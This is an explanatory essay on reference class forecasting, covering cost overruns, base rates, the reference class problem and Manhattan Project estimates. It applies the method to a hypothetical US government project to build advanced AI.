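# Choosing the reference class for forecasting a national AGI project

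## Reference class forecasting and what a national AGI project would be

Reference class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from the outcomes of similar past projects, called the reference class. The forecaster sets aside the project's own plan and looks at how far the past projects ran over budget, how late they finished and how many failed. Planners use the method mostly for roads, railways and other public works, where the record is long.

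No government has completed a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as a human. A forecaster therefore has to use the record of other kinds of projects. The obvious candidates are wartime weapons programs, space programs, infrastructure construction, government IT systems and big science. These lead to quite different forecasts, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which of them an AGI project resembles.

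### The planning fallacy and the outside view

Reference class forecasting began in psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people underestimate the cost, duration and risk of what they plan to do, and overestimate the benefits. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and people commit it even when they know that most similar tasks ran late. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted, near the end of the year, when they would finish their honors theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70% finished later than their own "realistic" estimate.

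*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's best-known illustration, about a committee he had joined to write a high-school curriculum for a new subject in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Another member then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert answered, with some discomfort, that about 40% of those teams had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He thought this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The committee carried on anyway. It finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

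The expert had forecast the same thing twice. He first took the inside view, looking at the plan, the people and the obstacles and imagining how the work would go from there. He then took the outside view, which meant ignoring those details and considering only how similar cases had ended.

The 40% deserves little weight because it depends on one man's memory of an unstated number of teams. Controlled studies show smaller effects in the same direction. In one that Flyvbjerg cites, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores before asking for the prediction, and that group's ratings were 20% lower, though still overconfident.

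### The three steps

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster first chooses a reference class broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough that its members are comparable. The forecaster then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class, from projects that came in under budget to disasters, and places the new project in that distribution.

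Placing the project need not mean handing it the class average. Kahneman and Tversky's original recipe starts from the planner's best guess and pulls it toward the average:

forecast = m + r × (g − m)

Here m is the class average, g is the planner's guess, and r, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well guesses of this kind have predicted outcomes before. Suppose that rail projects run 45% over budget on average, that a planner expects 10%, and that r is 0.2. The forecast is then 45 + 0.2 × (10 − 45), or 38%. If r is zero, the forecast is the class average. The forecaster also widens the range of plausible outcomes to match the spread of the class. Nobody has a track record for estimating r for an AGI project, which seems a good reason to keep it low.

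The choice of reference class matters even in a well-studied field. In Flyvbjerg's transport data, the average cost overrun was 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. A railway tunnel with a budget of $1 billion belongs to two of these classes, and the calculation doesn't determine which one to use. The forecast is $1.45 billion if the tunnel is classed as rail and $1.34 billion if it is classed with bridges and tunnels.

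Why trust the record over the plan at all? Flyvbjerg's answer is that the errors in plans are not random. Random errors would average out near zero, and these do not. Better data and better models should also have improved cost forecasts over the 70 years for which he has figures, and they did not. He puts the errors down to optimism bias, which is honest self-deception, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters lowball the cost to win approval. The outside view gets around both because it goes straight to outcomes. (It does so only if the promoter doesn't choose the class. Someone who can pick a flattering comparison can bring the optimism back in that way.)

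The UK Department for Transport and the Treasury first put the method into practice in 2004, when they adopted it for appraising large transport projects. Planners there add an "uplift" to their estimates, a percentage based on the record of past projects in the relevant class.

Flyvbjerg also concedes some limits that matter directly for AGI. The outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the record. A suitable class is harder to find when a project introduces an unfamiliar technology. The method works best for projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known techniques, such as a city's first metro line. A national AGI project would be new to its managers and would depend on techniques that nobody has yet worked out.

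### Cost overrun and its baseline

Cost overrun is the final cost minus the baseline cost, as a percentage of the baseline:

overrun = (final cost − baseline cost) ÷ baseline cost × 100

Both costs have to be in constant prices, or inflation will be counted as overspending. The baseline is the estimate that the final result is measured against, and much of the disagreement about overruns is about which estimate to use.

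Cost estimates tend to grow as a project goes on, so the size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose a parliament approves a tunnel at $10 billion, the estimate reaches $14 billion by the time the contractors sign, and the final bill is $18 billion. The overrun is 80% measured from approval and 29% measured from the contract.

In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) defend measuring overruns against the budget at approval. Two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, preferred the contract budget and argued that the earlier figure inflates overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the question, since the contract budget is useful for judging how well contractors perform and the approval budget for judging whether decision-makers knew what the project would cost. For a project that no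 government has yet approved, the approval budget is plainly the relevant one. Even this baseline may understate overruns, because politicians often commit to a project well before the formal decision, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that overruns against the estimate at that point are typically much higher.

A baseline can also be false from the start. The Sydney Opera House had a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars and opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of 102 million. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo call this overrun of about 1,400% the world record. But the architect's son, Kim Utzon, told Flyvbjerg that the published budget was a political figure, an eighth of the real one, and that the real overrun was about 100%. He was not a neutral source, since the overruns had ruined his father's reputation. If he was right, though, most of the record overrun came from a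 budget that was understated before construction began.

An AGI project could have a misleading baseline even if nobody intended to deceive. If a government took over work that private companies had half finished, the project's first official budget would come after much of the spending and perhaps after the hardest research. The overrun measured against that budget would look small, and it would be a poor guide to what a government starting earlier should expect.

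The largest record of overruns is a database of over 16,000 projects that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues built at Oxford. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner drew on it for their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*. The database gives overruns in real terms, with the baseline at the final investment decision, when the owner commits the money. This makes it possible to compare different types of project, which figures from scattered press reports do not allow.

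Researchers can measure overruns only in projects that kept usable accounts, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues say their transport samples are probably not representative. Well-run projects tend to keep better records, and managers of bad ones have reasons to withhold theirs, so true overruns are likely to be higher than the data show. The data also leave out projects that were never finished, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues define final cost as the cost at completion. The 40% of curriculum teams that gave up, for example, would be missing. This gap matters more for AGI than for roads, and forecasters have to estimate the chance of outright failure from other records.

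### Three base rates from one distribution

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a reference class, or how large it is. The same set of overruns yields several base rates, which can differ widely. For example, ten invented projects with overruns of 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 30, 60 and 440% have a median overrun of 15% and a mean of 60%.

- The mean overrun is 60%.
- The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth projects, is 15%.
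- The share of projects at least 50% over budget is 20%.

All of these figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A treasury that funds hundreds of such projects needs the mean, because adding 60% to every budget gives about the right total. A manager who wants even odds of staying within budget needs the median. Someone worried about an overrun large enough to end the project needs the share of projects in the tail. The mean is well above the typical result, since eight of the ten projects had overruns no more than half that size.

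The mean also depends heavily on a single project. Removing the 440% project lowers the mean from 60% to 18%, but the median only from 15% to 10%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues hold that overruns in large projects are systematically fat-tailed, which means that extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve predicts. A sample's average can then depend on whether it happens to include one or two disasters.

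Among 44 urban rail projects in the 2009 paper by Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, the average cost overrun was 45%, and a quarter of the projects ran at least 60% over. A city that added 45% to its budget would still face at least a one-in-four chance of falling well short. Like that city, a government launching one AGI project can't average its overruns over hundreds of projects, so it should care more about the median and the tail than about the mean.

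### What counts as a national AGI project

Governments already fund AI research, buy AI systems and regulate the companies that make them, so a definition of a national AGI project must distinguish it from these activities. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, a study built around a forecasting workshop, sets two conditions. The government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the system, and it must acquire the finished model so that it can decide how to deploy it.

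This definition is strict, and it excludes two cases from the study that come close. In the first, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can halt it, but the government acquires nothing because the company keeps the finished model. In the second, a law obliges companies to hand over a copy of any model with military uses, but the government does not control development because officials have no say while companies build the model. However, officials need not run the work from day to day, and a contractor may keep a copy of the model. A consortium of companies under government direction could qualify, as could a single contractor, a government laboratory, a company nationalized partway through, or one that the law compels to do the work.

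The project also needs a defined endpoint, because without one nobody can judge whether it is late or has failed. AGI is a poor endpoint because people disagree about what would count. The study uses a narrower target called AIR-10, an AI system that makes the research progress of leading AI teams ten times faster. In principle, organizers could test for it by randomly assigning research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the candidate system. Judges who did not know which teams had used the system would then rate the quality of the output. The system would pass if the one-week teams did as well as the ten-week teams.

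Probably nobody will ever run that experiment, in which case, under the study's definition, a panel of experts would judge from whatever evidence there was about the pace of research before and after the teams got the system. AIR-10 is therefore more measurable than AGI but still partly a matter of opinion. It covers only research on algorithms and model designs, not better chips or the engineering of large training runs, so a tenfold gain on this measure need not make AI as a whole advance ten times faster. A system could also, in principle, pass while remaining poor at many things that humans do well. AIR-10 is appealing because it identifies the point at which AI would begin to speed up its own development dramatically, which is what most advocates of a national project have in mind.

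### Proposals for a US project

The most official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In its 2024 annual report, the commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to and acquire AGI. It wanted the executive branch to have multiyear contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI a top priority rating for supplies. The recommendation included no total cost or completion date, so nothing in it could serve as a baseline.

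Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave a fuller picture the same year in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government's relationship with the AI companies might come to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of AI labs, cloud providers and the state. He did not expect outright nationalization. In his scenario, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would put trillions of dollars into chips and power.

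His case rests on the claim that AGI will be a decisive military technology. If so, he argues, no private company can protect it from Chinese spies, no chief executive should command it, and only a government can manage the dangers of the period when AI improves very fast. He says AGI belongs with nuclear weapons more than with the internet. He is in effect choosing a very small reference class. He does not present the comparison as reassuring, though, because he says the government was slow and clumsy in starting the atomic bomb effort and would be again.

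Forecasters took the idea of a national AGI project seriously but doubted that one would produce the first AGI. Anthony (2020) posed the question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 the combined estimate of its 89 forecasters was November 2027. On a related question, the site's users gave only an 11.2% chance that the group to develop the first AGI would be part of a government project. These estimates are compatible because a private company could develop AGI before a government project did, or a government could start its project after AGI had already been developed.

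### Where things stood in December 2026

No publicly known US program met both conditions by December 2026. A secret one is possible, and the original Manhattan Project was secret, but nothing public points to one. On September 29, 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so an official program with "Super Intelligence" in its title can be about any kind of AI. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left legal definitions unchanged, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still say "AI".

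The Genesis Mission, which Trump set up by executive order in November 2025, comes closest in scale to a national project. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as the flagship program of AI for science, joining 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It aims to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, and its stated aims do not include building AGI.

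Elsewhere the government has acted as a customer or a supervisor. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). In June Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release; the period was 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Early access lets officials examine a model but gives them no control over whether a company builds it.

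The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make these promises legally binding, but that would be regulation, and the companies would still decide what to build and would own the result.

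Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is less of a project than its name suggests. His social media post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), gave it the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead. It has four members, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, and its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that part of its job is to put the Accord into practice, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. A government might well begin with a coordinating office like this whether it planned to build AGI itself or leave that to companies.

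### The example project

We can compare forecasts from different reference classes by applying each class to the same project. The example project is a US effort that meets both conditions, with a baseline of $400 billion in constant dollars and four years to reach AIR-10. The baseline is the estimate at the formal decision to start, so that overruns are comparable with those in the Oxford database.

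The figures are illustrative, and no government has published such a plan. The $400 billion budget is a round number rather than an estimate of what AIR-10 would cost, but its annual rate of $100 billion is close to the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. That project took about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, and the same share of an economy of roughly $30 trillion would be $120 billion. Aschenbrenner's figure, in the trillions, is much larger. Overruns are expressed as percentages, so a reader who prefers another budget can rescale the results, though a project ten times larger may not behave the same way.

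A forecast for the example project has to cover its final cost, the time it takes to reach AIR-10, and the chance that it stops without getting there. A 50% cost overrun would bring the total to $600 billion, and a 50% schedule overrun would mean six years instead of four. Estimating the chance of stopping requires records that include abandoned projects, and such records are much harder to find.

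## How to judge whether a past project is a fair comparison

The example project would be a government program, a piece of software, a data center construction program and a scientific research effort. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and those classes have different records of overruns and failures. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem, and have argued about it since the nineteenth century.

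### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any single thing has countless properties, he observed, so it belongs to countless classes. In his invented example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so a doctor would keep him at home if judging by his nationality but send him to Madeira if judging by his disease.

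Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who understood probabilities as long-run frequencies, proposed a rule in 1949: use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Smith's doctor should look for English people with consumption who moved to Madeira. If nobody has counted enough of them, philosophers who follow Reichenbach hold that the doctor can conclude nothing. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* disputes this, arguing that knowing the rates for two classes is often enough for a reasonable forecast, even without good data on cases that belong to both. Forecasting an AGI project by combining several classes relies on this argument being right.

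It is also hard to know when to stop narrowing the class. Ideally, the forecaster would reach a class in which no further division changed the rate. But *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody can confirm this with finite data, because they would have to check every possible way of dividing the class.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that everyone faces the reference class problem, including people who don't define probability as frequency. Theorists who treat probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result must decide which set-up to consider. Those who treat it as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis must decide which evidence to include. Users of the classical theory, which counts equally possible cases, must choose how to divide up the cases. Someone who treats probability as mere personal belief can avoid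 the problem only by accepting almost any consistent set of beliefs, which doesn't help a forecaster. If that person wants beliefs to match known frequencies, they must choose which frequencies to use.

Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to something like a reference class. On this view, an AGI project's chance of failure depends on whether it is classed as a weapons program, an IT system or something else. Some of these classes may still be much more useful than others.

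### Three close cases or 300 loose ones

A narrow class contains few projects, and a broad one contains many that differ from the project at hand. A simple formula puts both problems on the same scale:

(typical error)² = s² ÷ n + d²

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of overruns within the class, and n is the number of projects in it. The dissimilarity, d, is the gap between the true average overrun for the class and the true average for projects that are actually like the new one. The typical error is how far off the forecaster's estimate of the average for those similar projects is likely to be.

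Suppose that s is 40 percentage points, close to the 38.4 points that *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg 2005) reports for 58 rail projects. The typical sampling error is then 40 ÷ √3, or 23 points, for three perfectly comparable projects and 2.3 points for 300 loosely comparable ones. The loose class therefore gives the better estimate unless its projects differ from the one being forecast in ways that shift the average by more than about 23 points.

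In Flyvbjerg's data, the average cost overruns for rail and road differ by 24 percentage points. A forecaster predicting a rail project would do slightly better with three past rail projects (typical error 22 points) than with all 167 roads (24 points). The 33 bridges and tunnels would be better than either, with a typical error of about 15 points, because their average overrun is only 11 points from that of rail.

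This calculation is possible only because Flyvbjerg has data on enough rail projects to show how far the other types differ from them. Nobody knows this difference, d, for AGI.

A larger class only slightly reduces the uncertainty in a forecast for a single project. In this example, overruns scatter by 40 points around the true average. Including the error in estimating that average, the total uncertainty is about 46 points with three projects and 40 with 300. A larger class helps much more with estimating the risk of rare disasters. If one project in 20 is a disaster, a class of three has an 86% chance of containing none, while a class of 300 will contain about 15. Fat tails make a small class even less reliable.

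*Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, gives some direct evidence on how narrow a reference class should be. It draws on interviews in which 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy ranked the properties that make projects similar. It then builds reference classes from 52 of the managers' real projects, matching on one to six of those properties. Matching on one property improved the accuracy of time forecasts by 2.2 percentage points and of cost forecasts by 1.1. Matching on five improved them by 6.9 and 3.8 points, and matching on six by slightly less, 6.6 and 3.2.

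Narrower classes gave more accurate forecasts up to a point, but the peak at five properties deserves little weight. Even if each property had only two values, five of them could divide 52 projects into 32 classes, most with one or two members. Servranckx and colleagues also tried adding a margin for the spread within each class, as a cautious forecaster might. This lowered accuracy by an average of 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost, perhaps because it made the forecasts too pessimistic.

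### Whether the shared feature causes the outcome

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They spent years searching the light for the pattern of frequencies that a simple vibrating object would produce. Atoms and tuning forks do both emit distinct frequencies, but the mechanisms are different, so the search was misguided.

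A past project is a fair comparison for a given forecast if the features it shares with the new AGI project plausibly caused its outcome, and the features on which they differ plausibly did not. It may not be enough that both projects are secret, expensive or famous. Forecasters have to apply this test separately to cost, schedule and failure, because a reference class that predicts one of these well may predict another poorly.

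The test can also help find a useful class for a new technology. In the 1970s the music company EMI entered the medical market with the first computed tomography (CT) scanner ever sold. EMI had little experience selling medical equipment, and competitors with established sales networks overtook it. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* argues that a reference class would have helped EMI plan its entry into the market. That is easy to claim in hindsight, but if weak distribution caused the failure, the relevant precedents were the many cases of companies entering unfamiliar markets.

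Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi looked for causal similarity when they first used the method in practice, on a proposed Edinburgh tram line in 2004. They screened rail projects for comparable regulation and contracts, then tested statistically whether the projects belonged together, which left 46. The promoters' estimate was about £319 million, made up of a base cost of £255 million and a 25% allowance. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that, based on the reference class, the project would need £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

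Five features seem most likely to affect the outcome of a national AGI project.

| Feature | What it mainly affects | The example project |
|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown science | Chance of failure; cost | Partly unknown, since no one has shown what AIR-10 requires |
| One-off or repeated units | Cost and schedule | Repeated for data centers, one-off for the research |
| Urgency | Schedule, often at the expense of cost | High if the government believes it is in a race |
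| Fixed or moving goal | Cost, schedule and whether anyone can measure them | Fixed on paper, by the AIR-10 test |
| Who pays | Honesty of the baseline | Taxpayers, through Congress |

Chemical plants provide some of the best evidence on projects that rely on unfamiliar science. The Rand Corporation studied 44 "pioneer" plants, owned by firms such as 3M, DuPont and Texaco, and found that construction cost more than twice the initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half of the plants were producing less than 75% of their design capacity, and a quarter less than 50%. The same companies forecast their conventional plants more accurately, so the owners' incentives probably don't explain the difference. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute it to companies building conventional plants more often and learning from them. The novelty of the process could explain it equally well, since pioneer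 plants are new as well as rare.

The way projects are funded helps explain why rail overruns are about twice as large as road overruns. Rail promoters typically compete for grants from a limited budget, which rewards them for making a project look cheap and popular. Road agencies usually receive a block of money to divide up. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, respondents named deliberate slanting as a main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. An AGI program seeking one very large appropriation from Congress would have the same incentive as the rail promoters.

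Promoters of privately funded projects can also be tempted to understate costs. Eurotunnel told investors in 1987 that a 10% allowance for unforeseen circumstances would be reasonable. The Channel Tunnel's construction costs ended up 80% over budget, and its financing costs 140% over.

The evidence on urgency is mixed. Flyvbjerg found that each year of delay after the decision to build a transport project added 4.64 percentage points to its construction cost overrun, so speed may save money. Delays and overruns may have common causes, though, in which case hurrying would save less. Haste can also mean starting before anyone knows what to build. Work on the Sydney Opera House began before the drawings or the money were ready, because the premier of New South Wales wanted it too far along for a successor to stop.

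Changing a project's goal can also distort its overrun figures. The Opera House's overrun was for a scaled-down version of the original design, so building what the government first approved would have cost even more. An AGI project could likewise stay within its budget by settling for a weaker system.

### How accurate analogies and reference classes have been

Most people who cite a precedent have only one or two in mind. McKinsey asked the head of a major film studio how many past films he usually compared with a new one when forecasting its revenue. He said he usually used one and had never used more than two. By contrast, in 2004, when the US army was struggling in Iraq, former US special forces officer Kalev Sepp compiled a list of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours.

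Using analogies more systematically seems to help. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, gave experts descriptions of eight conflicts and had them predict what the parties would decide. Some experts used their unaided judgment. Others listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then used a set procedure to derive a forecast from those ratings. Unaided forecasts were right 32% of the time, hardly better than chance, while structured-analogy forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

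The 60% figure comes from a subgroup, and *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, casts some doubt on it. In the thesis, structured analogies were again right 45% of the time, but expertise made no apparent difference. Role-playing the conflict was more accurate, at 62%.

In a related study by Green and Armstrong, unaided experts were no more accurate when they were more confident, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. The 68 forecasts they made with high confidence were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for the 35 made with low confidence. Random guessing would also have been right 28% of the time, according to Innovations Report's version of the same release. In all of these studies, participants chose among a few possible decisions in a conflict, so the results are more relevant to predicting whether a rival government would respond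 to an AGI project than to estimating what the project would cost.

Money was the subject of two tests by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. In a study of private-equity investment decisions, a reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies that the decision-maker already knew. In a study of film revenues, a method they call similarity-based forecasting produced better forecasts than regression models. The general idea is to keep many past cases but give the closer ones more weight:

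forecast = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each y is the outcome of a past case, and each w is its similarity to the new one. Suppose three past films earned $100 million, $60 million and $20 million, with similarity ratings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The weighted forecast is about $81 million, compared with a plain average of $60 million. Weighting reduces the need to choose between a narrow and a broad class, but the forecast is only as good as the ratings.

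McKinsey describes a private-equity exercise in which a group's median forecast for the return on one of its own investments was about 50%, more than double the return on the most similar investments. The group's own comparison cases didn't warrant that much optimism, but only the investment's eventual return could show which figure was closer. McKinsey also cites research in which using the correct reference class cut estimation errors by 70%. Forecasters don't know in advance which class is correct, so they should not count on a gain of that size in a real forecast.

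The evidence is more direct for ordinary projects. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with the usual alternatives on data from real projects. The alternatives included Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with randomly varied task lengths and costs, and earned value management, which projects the final result from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. Servranckx and colleagues measured gains of at most about seven points for time and four for cost, which suggests that the improvement can be real but modest.

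More accurate forecasts need not lead to smaller overruns. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, points out that psychologists developed reference class forecasting to correct honest mistakes, while politics also affects public projects. Park adds that the American Planning Association urged US planners to use the method alongside traditional ones, but the practice has not become common. The US government would probably have to make a deliberate effort to use it when planning an AGI project.

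### Selection on the outcome

The precedents that come easily to mind are usually successes. The Manhattan Project is famous because it produced a bomb, and the congressional commission that wanted a "Manhattan Project-like" program for AGI would be very unlikely to have named it after a failed project. Choosing comparison cases because of how they ended is called selection on the outcome, and a reference class chosen this way can't show how often such projects succeed.

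Lists of disasters have the same defect. Flyvbjerg names dozens of projects with cost overruns or disappointing benefits, including Boston's Big Dig, which was 275% over budget when it opened, and the Eurofighter jet. The list is good evidence that these problems occur in many countries and industries, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because Flyvbjerg chose projects that had gone wrong. Frequencies have to come from his statistical samples.

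Those samples still leave out projects that stopped before completion, and tests of forecasting methods can do the same. *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects’ Costs* compares eight methods on 420 public buildings in Turkey, using 316 to build models and 104 to check them. All 420 were finished, so the results can't show how well any of the methods predicts abandonment.

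Forecasts from completed projects are therefore conditional on finishing. The chance of finishing within a given budget is:

P(finish within budget) = P(finish) × P(within budget, given that the project finishes)

Suppose 100 projects start, 40 stop early, and half of the other 60 finish within 150% of their baseline cost. A database of only completed projects would suggest a 50% chance of finishing within that limit, but for a project that has not yet begun, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

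Cancellation can also make overruns look smaller. Governments are presumably more likely to cancel projects whose costs are out of control, which removes the worst cases from the record. In the earlier example of ten invented projects, cancelling the one with the 440% overrun would have cut the mean overrun from 60% to 18%.

A well-run project can be cancelled. A government might stop its AGI project because a private company reached AGI first. This would still count in the forecast as stopping without reaching AIR-10, but the cancellation rate of railways would be a poor guide to how likely it is, because the causes differ.

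The remedy is to choose the class by features that were visible on the day of approval, list every project that had them, and record how each one ended. This is hard even for public works, and much harder for secret programs, because a government can hide a secret program's failure more easily than its success.

### The dispute over "reference class tennis"

All of this leaves room for forecasters to choose a class that gives the answer they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He was discussing forecasts of what would happen if AI began to improve itself. One commenter had classed the idea with beliefs in a coming new world, which by the commenter's count had never come true, while the economist Robin Hanson had classed it with sudden accelerations in growth.

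Hanson's reference class had four members. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that the next era's doubling time would be one or two weeks. The result is sensitive to how one extrapolates. The three transitions shortened the doubling time by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 60, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives 3 to 14 weeks.

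Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick precedents, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and would conclude that people who expect continuity end up looking far too conservative. But he preferred not to forecast by picking precedents. His best argument concerns the evidence for the outside view. When students finished their last assignments is a good predictor of when they will finish the next one, because there are many past cases and the new case is as similar to them as they are to one another. He compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one assignment differs from the next, so experiments with students can't show that a forecaster should trust four growth eras over reasoning about causes. He thought reasoning about causes could support weak, qualitative predictions.

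Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's other arguments at length. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. An outside view uses simple, visible features whose value is widely known, while an inside view depends on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. His best argument was that concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement" also need a track record. Someone who rejects growth statistics because they leave out too much should explain what those concepts leave out, and how well people have predicted with them before. Neither man had a scored record of forecasts about changes of this size, which they would need to settle the matter.

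Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, later objected to how people used the term "outside view". They had come to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, distrusting strange ideas and adjusting a guess by feel. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He argued that evidence for the original method was giving these other practices undeserved credibility. He had no objection to reference classes, but wanted people to name their method so that others could ask which class they had chosen and why. One reader replied that most intellectuals still give outside views too little attention, and that people who give up a poor one may replace it with a worse inside view.

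Yudkowsky's objection seems stronger for the research needed to reach AIR-10 than for an AGI project's data centers, contracts and congressional budgets. Those parts have many close precedents, so past overruns should be informative about them. The research has far fewer, and using a reference class to estimate its chance of success is closer to what Yudkowsky would call an analogy.

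## Wartime and military weapons programs

People who call for a national AGI project usually have a weapons program in mind, most often the Manhattan Project, the US effort that built the first atomic bombs. Officials make the comparison too. In February 2025, US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

Rivalry between states plausibly affects how such projects turn out, because it affects how much governments will spend. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) point out that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project took about the same share of US GDP at their peaks. Large scientific projects without the same strategic urgency got far less. Governments still spend heavily for smaller military advantages. Levin and Maas expected the F-35 fighter, for example, to cost the United States about $16 billion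 a year for 60 years.

Secrecy also matters because it shuts out people who might stop a project. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the bomb's budget before a congressional committee. The early money came from Roosevelt's discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked about it. The example project would have a rival and a fixed goal, but no government could hide that it was spending $100 billion a year.

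### The Manhattan Project's estimates and results

In December 1942, when Bush sought Roosevelt's approval for a full-scale effort, he guessed that the atomic bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). Wartime inflation explains only a little of this 400% overrun. Bush's guess is comparable to the example project's baseline because he made it at roughly the same stage.

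An earlier estimate was much further off. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of British scientists studying whether a bomb was feasible, estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. Ord (2022) calculates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. The committee expected each bomb to cost $1.4 million to produce, and the real figure was about 70 times higher.

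By 1941 the committee's scientists had a fairly good idea of what a bomb would be like, but a very poor idea of what it would cost to make. The committee expected a bomb to need 10 kg of uranium-235 and to explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times as much uranium-235, though it would have worked with less than half that amount, and its yield was about 13,000 tons. These errors are small compared with the error in an estimate published in 1939, which put the required mass at 13 to 44 tons.

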